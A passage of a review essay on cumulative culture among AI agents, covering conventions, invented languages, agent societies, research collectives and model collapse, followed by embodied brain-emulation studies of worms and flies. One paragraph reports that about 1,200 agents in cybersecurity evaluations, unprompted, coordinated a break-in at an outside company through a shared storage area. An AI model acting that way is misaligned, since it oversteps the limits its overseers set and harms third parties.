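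Text conveys facts, arguments and stories well, but it conveys skill rather poorly. In the 1970s Harry Collins, the sociologist who later wrote about being embedded in a society, studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but none of the laboratories he studied got a laser to work from articles alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and who knew more than they had written down and probably more than they could have. This gap shrinks as people record more. Forum posts and repair videos, for example, include a lot that journals omit.

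Social norms are in the record too, but mostly as descriptions. A novel can show that jumping a queue makes people angry, whereas a child who jumps one gets glared at. Developers give models something a little like the child's lesson by having people rate a model's answers, then adjusting the model to give fewer of the kinds that rate badly. Farrell and colleagues put the number of these raters in the tens of thousands. So a model has learned some norms from people's disapproval, although those people were paid strangers and not a community it lives in. Once the model is released, a rude answer has no consequences for it unless the developer trains it again.

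### What a model keeps from its users

Models could learn some of what text leaves out by working with people, if they retained it. As of late 2026 they retain little. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, typically stay fixed once it is in use, as *TerraLingua* (2026) notes of systems built on language models.

Within one conversation a model can learn things like a user's vocabulary and what went wrong last week. This information is in the text the model is reading, and the model loses it when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Many assistants save notes about a user, or search old conversations and add what they find to the new one. Developers may also train later models on conversations, where their terms and the user's settings allow it, but that takes months and blends each person's contribution with everyone else's.

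An assistant therefore retains mainly what fits in a note. A note can record that a user prefers short answers, but not the feel for a difficult client that a colleague develops over a year. What an assistant learns from one person also tends not to reach other users. If a nurse explains how her ward really works, a nurse at another hospital will probably never benefit. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it means that very little knowledge accumulates.

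Agents that do research have the same problem. *Agora* (2026) points out that an agent's findings are hard to use in later sessions if the only record is a transcript or temporary files. Agora is a shared store, based on the version-control software Git, where agents publish their work for others to extend. It is also meant to keep failed approaches and open questions visible, which a table of the best scores would leave out.

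### Learning by watching

An agent can also learn by watching someone, as an apprentice does. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an agent to do this in a simulated landscape with hills and obstacles. The agent had to visit a set of spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each mistake. With five spheres, it had a one in twelve chance of guessing a correct order.

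During training, a scripted expert that knew the order came and went at random. The agent therefore did best if it followed the expert and remembered the route. To measure this, the researchers compared the agent's score with the expert present throughout (*A*_full), present for the first half (*A*_half) and absent (*A*_solo), relative to the expert's own score *E*:

CT = ½ (*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½ (*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

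An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves scores about 0.75, and one that also remembers scores about 1. In a simple version of the world, the agent first learned to follow and then to remember. Eventually it could work out the order by itself, so its score on this measure fell back towards 0. By then it was slightly more efficient than the expert, which wasted time passing through the centre of each sphere when touching it was enough.

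The agent was copying the expert. In each of 1,000 trials, the expert demonstrated one of two equally good directions round the spheres, and every circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. It could also learn from a human player, though the researchers tested only one, a member of their own team. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent copied that too and kept following it after the expert left. This isn't surprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. For knowledge to accumulate, learners also have to notice when their teachers are wrong.

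### Passing knowledge down the generations

Bhoopchand and colleagues studied a single step from teacher to pupil. Cook and colleagues repeated such steps over generations of agents on three small tasks: learning a sequence of digits, finding the right order of goals on a grid, and finding a short route between cities whose positions the agent could not fully see. Each new agent could watch the best one from the previous generation, but less and less often over time, so it had to learn to act alone.

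They did this in two ways. In the first, the weights stayed fixed and a generation lasted for a single episode, so agents passed on only what they had found out about the current problem. In the second, every generation was a new network that trained from scratch. Cook and colleagues compare the first with accumulating knowledge and the second with accumulating skills.

The generations generally did better than a single long-lived learner. On the digit task, new networks that had watched one earlier generation outperformed a single network that trained for as long as five generations. This is the clearest case of AI agents passing the accumulation test, but the comparison may favour the generations. Each generation contained several agents, only the best of which served as a model for the next, and the inequality does not count the others. Also, on the route task with fixed weights, the long-lived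 learner failed to learn much, so the researchers compared the generations with a version of it trained on shorter episodes.

Part of the advantage came from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time tends to get stuck in what it learned first, and resetting its last layers helped even when it had no predecessors to learn from. Agents did best with both resets and predecessors. Cook and colleagues also found that agents accumulated less if the experts they trained with were too good, apparently because the agents relied on copying and explored too little.

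Language can also carry knowledge between generations. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent had two lives in a video game and then wrote advice for its successor. Over ten generations and ten games, every later generation did better on average than the first. In two of the games, later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these was a puzzle in which a single wrong push could make success impossible, even for a player who knew the rules. However, the reported improvement is over an agent with two lives, and the accumulation test requires a comparison with one agent that has all twenty lives.

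Whether advice helps also depends on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents chose how much to give one another. After each round, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The increase with Claude may not show that better strategies were spreading, because a model might tend to make a strategy more generous each time it rewrites it.

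### Conventions and invented languages

A culture also has conventions, which can be useful even if they never improve. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied conventions in groups of 24 language-model agents. In each interaction, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

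With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no significant preference on their first choice, so the bias arose as agents reacted to each other. A large enough minority that always used a different letter could overturn the convention.

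Critics objected that the models' training data probably described such experiments, and that the models were only repeating the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the collective bias and the tipping points do not follow trivially from the rules of the game. Agents never trained on human text would provide better evidence. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports conventions in populations of neural networks trained without human language, which makes it unlikely that training on human text is the only cause.

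Agreeing on a letter is a very small achievement, since one letter is as good as another. A language is more useful. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents the task of saving an imaginary alien. One agent could see the alien's symptoms and treat it, while the other had the treatment instructions, which changed every round. Every character they sent used up time. When they were limited to 150 characters and could discuss their performance between rounds, the stronger models invented a shorthand that people could not follow. The agents could also use it to form and understand new expressions. With a limit of 2,000 characters, they kept using English.

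The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer, which could see earlier messages and actions but not the discussions in which the others had defined their terms. Newcomers learned the language from how the others used it and by asking questions, especially about terms whose meaning they could not work out from the parts. Weaker models that had failed to invent a language could learn an existing one. Similarly, the trained chimpanzees' companions learned a puzzle-box skill they had not been able to invent. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues claim only that language models have the potential for cumulative culture. That seems right, because a newcomer that learns a shorthand preserves it, but cumulative culture also requires someone to improve on it.

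### Larger societies

Putting more agents together is not enough to create a culture. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines Moltbook, a social network that it reports had about 2.6 million AI agents. The agents posted, commented and voted a great deal but hardly influenced each other. They mostly ignored feedback and kept writing as they had before. No lasting leaders emerged, and when agents named influential members, they often made up the references. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. However, their study dates from February 2026, when the site was new, and the agents had little they needed to do together.

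Agents in TerraLingua's simulated world have more reason to cooperate. They need energy to survive, live for a limited time and can leave behind written objects that others can read and change. *TerraLingua* reports division of labour, attempts at government, and families of objects in which later ones build on earlier ones. This looks like cumulative culture, but a language model did most of the judging, and a longer series of elaborate texts doesn't necessarily contain more knowledge. A comparison with one long-lived agent would help to settle whether the culture is cumulative.

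Agents can also organize themselves quickly when a task rewards it. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared storage area into a message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at the company Hugging Face. Within days, without being asked, they had created coordinators, separate workstreams, mailboxes and rules for vetoing plans. These are recognizable institutions, but a few days is too short to show whether later agents would have improved on them.

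A group can also keep believing something after it stops being true. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of 16 agents had jobs to finish. One resource became available again, but the agents' shared report still showed that it had no capacity. Few agents used it, so few could discover that it worked. The groups finished more work when they were told in their instructions that resources could recover, even if they weren't told when.

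### Agents that build on each other's research

Research is a better place to look for accumulation, because improvements can often be checked. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, where agents work on open mathematical problems. The agents can see the best solutions so far, discuss them and test their own with a public checking program. Between March and May 2026, they set new records on 11 problems.

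One problem was the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In eleven dimensions nobody knows, and the best known arrangement had 582 balls for about 40 years before recent work raised it to 593. An agent on the platform published an arrangement of 594 in which some balls still overlapped very slightly. Another agent took it over, used a different measure of the overlap that was easier to reduce, and noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were approaching whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exact arrangement with no overlap. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to reach 604 balls.

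Here agents built on one another's work and produced a result that was new to mathematics. But one agent with all the computing time might have done just as well. Some of the other records are tiny improvements, including one in the seventh decimal place, and a separate system later beat the platform's record on another problem. The people who run the agents don't have to identify themselves, so it is hard to know how much they helped.

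Asaria and colleagues have built a much larger system, with some ten thousand research agents. A few hundred of them lead groups and compete for computing time by writing proposals, which other agents review. One person sets the budget and the broad topics but assigns no work. When this person asked for better ways to train language models, the agents chose to study "growing" a large model from a smaller one. An early group found a small gain but did not know whether to count the computation used to train the small model. A different group rebuilt the experiment with that computation included, and reported the same quality as ordinary training with about 30% less computation.

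Human science also accumulates when researchers choose a follow-up question because an earlier paper left it open. The result is less certain, because other groups of agents tested the claim and did not all agree, and no outside reviewer had checked the papers. Asaria and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet compared their society with other ways of organizing agents that use the same amount of computation.

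Agents do not always share, even when sharing would help. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that worked for several days to improve a language model. For almost 16 hours they read each other's files but left no notes for one another and used none of each other's trained models. Then the operator told them that the team's result was what counted, an instruction the children at the puzzle box had not needed in order to share. All four agents were using a better training method within six hours of one agent first using it. Late in the project, 28 of the 32 models they evaluated built on training by all four agents.

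### One agent with the same budget

Groups also waste effort that a single agent would not. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents that could not see each other's work tried to improve a language model's training. Five of them found the same first improvement within two experiments, and such duplication used about a third of their budget. They ended with worse results than a team that shared its findings. This is good evidence for sharing within a group, but a single agent with the whole budget and a record of its own experiments would have had no reason to repeat the discovery.

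Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents and teams more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and several kinds of team the same number of tokens (short pieces of text) to reason about questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% correct, against 38.0% for a pair that debated and 37.6% for a team that worked in sequence. The teams did better with 100 tokens, but this was too few for useful reasoning. With more tokens, single agents matched or beat the teams.

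Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it sees, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team may win when it doesn't, for instance because the text is too long. Science is an extreme case of this, since nobody can keep all of chemistry in mind. Their questions also took minutes and not generations, so there was little to accumulate.

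It is not obvious what counts as a generation of language models. An agent with fixed weights that reads notes left by another copy of the same model is in much the same position as one reading its own notes. People need successors because they die and can't copy their memories. A model that keeps good notes may get many of the benefits of cumulative culture from those notes, without other agents.

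Companions would still be useful if they had different ideas or caught each other's mistakes. But language models are fairly similar to one another. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. They try to create variety by making some agents take risks and others doubt everything, but it is not yet clear whether such roles can replace the differences that people get from living different lives.

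### Learning from model output

Human culture survives imperfect copying partly because people keep checking what they learn against the world. Models that learn only from each other's output can't do this. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output, the text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

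When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare fact, and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A successor that never sees the fact can't pass it on, so over enough generations nearly all such facts will be lost. Farrell and colleagues raise a related worry about culture in general, that models are most accurate about common situations and may make people's writing more alike.

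*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) relates this problem to older research on chains of learners. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved one of its main results in 2007. If each learner sees only what the last one produced, and picks explanations in proportion to how likely it judges them to be true, the chain ends up reflecting what the learners were inclined to believe from the start, regardless of what the first learner knew.

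But this decline is avoidable. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round of training. Other researchers showed in the same year that models don't have to collapse if developers keep the old text when they add the new. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games and kept improving, because the rules of Go determined who had won. The checking program on EinsteinArena does the same job for arrangements of balls. No program can check ideas in medicine or history within seconds, so a society of agents would still depend on slow experiments, or on people, to find out which ideas were worth passing on.

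## What happens when a simulated nervous system is given a body?

Chalmers's software option was to emulate a brain together with its body and surroundings. Nobody can yet do this for a human or even a mouse, so the nearest tests use much smaller animals: the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (about 300 neurons) and the fruit fly (about 140,000 in its brain). Biologists have made a connectome of each, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. Other researchers have turned these maps into running models and connected the models to simulated bodies.

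Some of the simulated animals move very realistically. But a good model of a fly's body can walk convincingly even under a controller that isn't based on a fly's brain, so researchers have to test separately whether the connectome produced the walking.

### What counts as an emulation?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum standard for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other) and distinguish different types of cell. It must also represent each neuron as at least a single point with its own activity, and run on the timescale of individual nerve impulses. The threshold for "nearly all" is 95% on the report's website and 90% in its full text.

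The list does not mention a body, so a model with no senses or muscles could qualify. It could also qualify while being inaccurate, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question. They see a body mainly as a way to test accuracy. If researchers put the model in a simulated or robotic body and it behaves differently from the animal, something is missing or wrong. They would like future standards to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, but found that connecting brain models to bodies and interactive surroundings is not yet standard practice.

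Dreyfus and the enactivists saw the body as a requirement for intelligence, not as a way to check a model. Zanichelli and colleagues do not take a side. They say experts disagree about whether an emulation should include the whole body, and they think only experiments can settle which details are essential.

An essay in Asterisk magazine on simulating worms proposes a stricter test. The simulated worm should respond as a real worm would when someone pokes it or shines a light on it, and keep behaving like a worm without its errors building up over time.

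### One trip round the loop

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, describes a complete sensorimotor loop in unusual detail. Suppose someone pushes a joint in the simulated fly's leg so that it bends:

1. A physics engine, which is a program that computes how objects move when forces act on them, works out the new angle of the joint.
2. Once a millisecond, a model of the leg's sense organs converts the angle and speed of the joint into firing rates. These go to the particular sensory neurons that detect such things in a real fly.
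3. Every tenth of a millisecond, the program updates the whole network. Each impulse takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neurons, where it raises or lowers their voltage. Any neuron that reaches its threshold fires too.
4. When a motor neuron fires, a model of a muscle pulls harder on the joint. In the simplest version, each impulse closes 40% of the gap between the muscle's present activation and full activation, which then fades over about 12 milliseconds.
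5. The physics engine combines this pull with gravity and contact with the ground, and moves the leg in steps of a hundredth of a millisecond. The joint now has a new angle, and the loop starts again.

If the model is right, the leg should stiffen against the push, as a real fly's leg does.

The model neurons are very simple. Each follows an equation that Philip Shiu and colleagues used for the whole fly brain in 2024:

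τ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest over about τ = 20 milliseconds. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. An impulse from another neuron changes *g* by the number of synapses between the two, multiplied by a fixed weight. The impulse raises *g* if the other neuron's chemical transmitter excites and lowers it if the transmitter inhibits. Muñoz Arias used a weight of 0.275 millivolts for one of his two connectomes. At that weight, a neuron at rest needs about 160 excitatory synapses to be active at once before it fires.

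The connectome supplies the number of synapses, and researchers can predict each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images used to make it. Muñoz Arias had to get everything else from other experiments or choose it himself. For example, he guessed that the leg's sensory neurons fire at most 200 times a second, and when he tried 100 the leg did not resist the push. He lists about 150 such assumptions, which is helpful because other studies of this kind must make many of the same choices.

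### The worm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. It is about a millimetre long, its neurons are arranged in much the same way in every individual, and an ordinary computer can run a model of its nervous system. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through images of several worms, but 40 years later there is still no complete emulation.

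OpenWorm, an open community project that began in 2011, combined a detailed model of the worm's body with models of its neurons. The simulated worm could crawl. But as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, signals went only from the neurons to the body, so there was no sensorimotor loop. The simulated worm couldn't find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. The project also had to use figures from other animals, because researchers had recorded the electrical properties of only a few kinds of the worm's ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's voltage).

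Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* reports on a simpler experiment, in which software that followed the connections between the worm's neurons drove a wheeled Lego robot. A robot like this can turn back from a wall, but a toy with a bumper switch can do the same, so this behaviour falls far short of supporting the title's claim that the robot has a worm's mind.

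BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, connects a worm's nervous system to a body, so that the worm's movements change what it senses next. It senses its surroundings, and 96 muscles bend its soft body through a simplified fluid towards food. Its neurons have realistic shapes and 14 types of ion channel. The researchers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real worms and set the others by analogy with similar ones. An optimization program adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The data therefore determined which neurons connect, but the program determined how strongly, and it was not constrained by what biologists know about which neurons excite and which inhibit.

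The model produced one realistic behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards food. It includes 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, so it falls well short of the minimum standard. When the researchers removed its synapses or the branches of its neurons, its activity broke down and it moved forward less well. The crawl therefore depended on a connected network, but perhaps not on the worm's specific wiring. A stronger test would be to scramble the connections, optimize the scrambled network in the same way and see whether it could also crawl.

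Experiments on living worms provide independent evidence that the connectome leaves out important things. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in living worms and measured how other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because worm neurons also influence each other by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes these chemicals. They also report that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, which suggests some of the connections in any one map may not matter much.

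### Two bodies for a fly

Researchers can choose between two detailed bodies for a simulated fruit fly. NeuroMechFly came first, in 2022. Its makers at the Swiss university EPFL later corrected its leg joints and added virtual eyes and antennae. NeuroMechFly is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly and has 87 independent joints. The other body, flybody, can fly as well as walk.

Neither NeuroMechFly nor flybody needs a brain to look lifelike. A researcher can replay a real fly's recorded movements in NeuroMechFly, for instance to estimate forces that are too hard to measure in the animal. In flybody, artificial neural networks that were not copied from anything in a fly learned to imitate recordings of real flies. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) points out that simulated bodies are still crude in some ways. They usually consist of rigid parts, with simplified muscles and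 sense organs. Modellers often have to choose how much force a given signal produces, because nobody has measured it.

In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video in which the brain controlled a fly's body in a virtual world. Eon Systems explains that it combined existing parts, including a model of the fly brain that uses Shiu's type of neuron, a model of the visual system, and NeuroMechFly. (Shiu is a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report and holds shares in Eon, which the report discloses.)

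The connectome Eon used covers only the brain. The neurons that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, so something else had to turn the brain's signals into steps. Muñoz Arias says the connection went through a few hand-chosen descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the cord. Eon did not publish a paper or its code with the announcement, so outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

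### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bingni Brunton and colleagues replied with a deliberately absurd experiment. *The digital sphinx* (2026) put a worm's connectome into a fly's body.

They built a fixed network from the worm's 302 neurons, with the strength of each connection set by its number of synapses. The fly's body has 148 sensors for the position and movement of its parts, and they connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs, rewarding it for matching the recorded movements of real flies.

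The sphinx walked like a fly, with realistic joint movements and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. The worm's network only had to pass on information about the legs in a recoverable form, and the trained network could then produce the walking. Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour is possible without realistic biology, and that we can learn nothing about either animal from their model.

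This is a convincing warning, though reviewers for the journal *eLife* found gaps in it. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they did not try one. One reviewer suggested adding a shuffled connectome or some other simple system as a comparison. Two others noted that worms move by rhythmic wriggling, so the worm's network might contain a useful rhythm after all. One of them also asked the harder question of whether the researchers could have told from the trained model if it meant anything, had they used a fly's brain and sensible connections to the senses.

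Training is sometimes legitimate. Animals also tune their nervous systems as they develop, and some modellers use training to stand in for that. It becomes a problem when the trained part is powerful enough to perform the task when connected to almost any network.

### Does training work better with the real wiring?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made the kind of comparison the reviewers wanted. They fixed a network's connections to match the fly's brain and trained everything else, including the parts that take in sensory input and control the body, and a set of numbers describing each neuron. The network first learned to copy flybody's existing controller and then improved by trial and error. It could start walking, walk straight, turn and fly.

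They gave other networks the same training. On the hardest turning test, the average error in the fly's orientation was:

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 8° |
| Connectome with shuffled connections | 14° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 14° |
| Random network | 125° |

The real connectome also learned faster and did best on the three easier tests. But the shuffled version still walked straight with an error of about 8 degrees, compared with 5 or 6 for the real one. So the fly's wiring helps a trained controller, which can do fairly well without it.

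It is also unclear which features of the wiring help. The shuffling kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but not where they went, which would mix up the left and right sides of the brain. Keeping the two sides apart might account for much of the advantage. Jin and colleagues also counted glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, although the other fly models treat it as inhibitory. If the other models are right, many connections in this network have the wrong sign, and training compensated for the errors.

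### An untrained fly that finds food

Simulating a nervous system without training it avoids the confusion that training introduces. This became easier once biologists had mapped the brain and nerve cord of the same fly, because a signal could then be followed from the senses to the legs within one connectome. A researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* called the earlier maps "kind of disembodied".

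Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map of this kind from a female fly. They ran it with Shiu's published settings, without changing them to suit the body. They first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven worked as they do in the animal and stopped working when the connections were shuffled. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), and bitter substances suppressed that neuron.

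Another test showed that the connectome leaves out an electrical connection involved in jumping. When an object looms, a pair of large neurons called giant fibres triggers a fly's jump. In the model, the giant fibres responded but the neurons for the jumping muscles did not. The electrical connection joins the two in a real fly, and the signal got through once Minnick and colleagues added it to the model by hand.

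They then put the network in NeuroMechFly and released 20 simulated flies, one at a time, in nine arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour. On average a fly reached 95% of the sources. With shuffled connections it reached 18%, and when the researchers replayed its leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. They concluded that navigation needed both the real wiring and feedback from the senses. If they are right, this would be the best evidence so far that an emulated nervous system can produce useful behaviour in a body without training.

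Two fixed rules connected the network to the body. One converted odours and looming objects into activity in the sensory neurons. The other used activity in the motor neurons and the output of the mushroom body, a part of the brain that deals with odours, to produce steps. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system from the paper and found that the second rule did most of the steering. It slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger, which turned the fly towards the source. The network supplied a single number that set how strongly the fly turned and whether it turned towards the odour or away from it.

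To test this, Muñoz Arias switched the rule off, and in another version fixed the number at +1. The flies reached these numbers of sources out of 32:

| Network | Rebuilt system | Rule switched off | Number fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | 22.8 | 1.9 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled connections | 6.2 | not reported | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 2.7 | not reported | 24.8 |

Wandering at random also reached 1.9 sources, so without the rule, the real connectome did no better than chance. With the number fixed, a shuffled or damaged network did as well as the real one. The original comparison was accurate, because shuffling did ruin the fly's performance. But shuffling did this by shrinking one number, not by destroying a circuit for navigation.

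The rebuilt fly scored 71%, below both the original's 95% and a target Muñoz Arias had set in advance. He also had to fill some gaps in the published description. A test with the original code would therefore be better. Still, Minnick and colleagues had traced the wiring's effect to the output of the mushroom body, which fits his explanation well.

The same explanation may apply to their other main result, in which a simulated fly learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached. Learning weakened some synapses in the mushroom body, which shifted its output from approach to avoidance, and the rule would then have turned the fly away from the odour. The learning became specific to one odour only after they cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of the original. Without that change, any odour activated about 68% of the cells used to distinguish odours, compared with 5 to 10%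 in a real fly.

### What the wiring does without help

Muñoz Arias ran his own experiments on two connectomes, one from a female fly and one from a male. Each model has about 160,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. Like Minnick's model, they nearly meet the minimum standard for an emulation. They may not meet the requirement for diverse cell types, because the neurons all have the same electrical properties and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

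He labelled every engineered part that stood in for something the nervous system failed to do, and made it possible to switch each one off. The main results were:

| Behaviour | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts | Yes | Yes |
| Resists a push on a leg joint | Yes | Yes, more weakly |
| Signals take-off when an object looms | Yes | No |
| Backs away from a touch on the antenna, using an engineered walking controller | Yes | No |
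| Extends the proboscis to sugar underfoot | No | No |
| Stands up | No | No |
| Walks on six legs | No | No |
| Stays upright in free flight | No | No |

Some of the differences come from gaps in the data, because much of the female's left visual system is unlabelled. The comparison includes only one animal of each sex, so it can't show how male and female flies differ in general.

To find out which results depended on the wiring, he shuffled it in different ways. The feeding response disappeared when he shuffled connections freely, but survived when he swapped partners only among neurons of the same type. It nearly disappeared when he kept the connections but shuffled how many synapses each one had. This suggests that the feeding response needs the right types of neuron connected with the right strengths, but that individual neurons within a type are interchangeable. The leg's resistance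 to a push depended more on the exact wiring, and usually weakened even when he swapped only neurons of the same type.

In a second set of experiments, Muñoz Arias kept the nervous system and replaced the muscles with motors, springs and artificial muscles. Across 20 combinations for each fly, the leg still resisted a push in 39 cases out of 40. If Block is right, a modeller does not have to copy the body faithfully, because anything that exchanges suitable signals with the brain will do. That was nearly true for this reflex, although it disappeared in the male when the joints had too much damping.

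The simulated fly could not walk on its own. It lay as low as a limp fly, and when he started its legs moving, it stepped with one or two at a time and tipped over. To make it walk, he had to use NeuroMechFly's engineered controller, with the connectome sending only commands to go forward, back up or turn. The fly then walked at about 5 to 14 millimetres a second. Its speed depended on how quickly its motors or muscles could respond, not on which kind they were, and a fast motor moved it nearly twice as fast as a slow one. Realistic walking therefore requires a much more accurate body than a realistic reflex does.

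Flight gave similar results. Impulses from the motor neurons were enough to make the wings beat, and certain descending neurons controlled their power and direction. But the fly tipped over within about a quarter of a second. Only flybody's trained controller could keep it in the air, and with that controller running, the connectome could steer it.

These failures are not good evidence that a brain can't be emulated. Muñoz Arias gives several ordinary explanations. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength. The models also leave out learning, most electrical connections, and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. The simulated body may also be part of the problem, since in free flight it loses half its rotation within about half a wingbeat, while a real fly takes about two.

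They do show that a connectome alone is not yet a copy of an animal. A copied adult brain is supposed to contain whatever the adult gained from growing up in a body. Some of that is presumably stored in the strengths of its synapses, which these maps do not record, so a model built from the map loses it. A trained controller fills the gap with new learning, but then it is hard to say how much of the original animal the model still copies.

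### A fly without company

None of the simulated animals in these studies lives in a society. The closest example Zanichelli and colleagues describe is a task in which one simulated fly follows another, which requires keeping the other fly in view but hardly any social understanding. So researchers have begun to test the bodily half of Chalmers's software option, but not the cultural half. Worms and flies would be poor subjects for testing the cultural half anyway, since they have nothing like cumulative culture.

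Worms and flies do have simpler social lives. Male worms leave food to look for mates, and male flies court females by chasing them and singing with their wings. With connectomes from a male and a female fly, researchers could simulate both flies in one arena and see whether the male courts the female. No one seems to have tried this, and currently neither simulated fly could walk up to the other without an engineered controller.

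## How much computation would a simulated body and physical surroundings add?

Chalmers conceded that simulating a brain's surroundings might take more resources than simulating the brain alone, but didn't say how much more. Sandberg and Bostrom had already estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that a convincing world would need a "minuscule fraction" of the brain's computation and that the body would not be a major bottleneck, so they left both out of their forecasts.

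The conclusion follows from the assumptions for most kinds of brain model. But how much computation the body and surroundings add, relative to the brain, depends on how finely the modeller copies the brain. If the body needs as much detail as the brain, the added computation would no longer be smaller than the brain's.

Sandberg and Bostrom measure computation in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. One TFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS. Most of their figures are accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and they call the figures for the brain "quite debatable".

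### Three simulators

In their design, an embedded system consists of three programs. The brain emulator computes what the neurons do. The body simulator turns the brain's commands into muscle contractions, moves the limbs, tracks internal conditions such as blood sugar, and sends sensory signals back. The environment simulator tracks everything around the body and calculates what reaches its eyes, ears and skin. When an emulated woman reaches for a cup, her brain emulator sends commands and the body simulator moves her arm. The environment simulator then detects that her fingers have touched the cup, and the body simulator sends the pressure signal to her brain.

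Because these are separate programs, the modeller can choose a different level of detail for each. The brain has to be an emulation, but the cup only has to look and feel like a cup. The environment simulator is also the easiest place to connect the woman to the outside world, for example through a simulated telephone that can call real ones.

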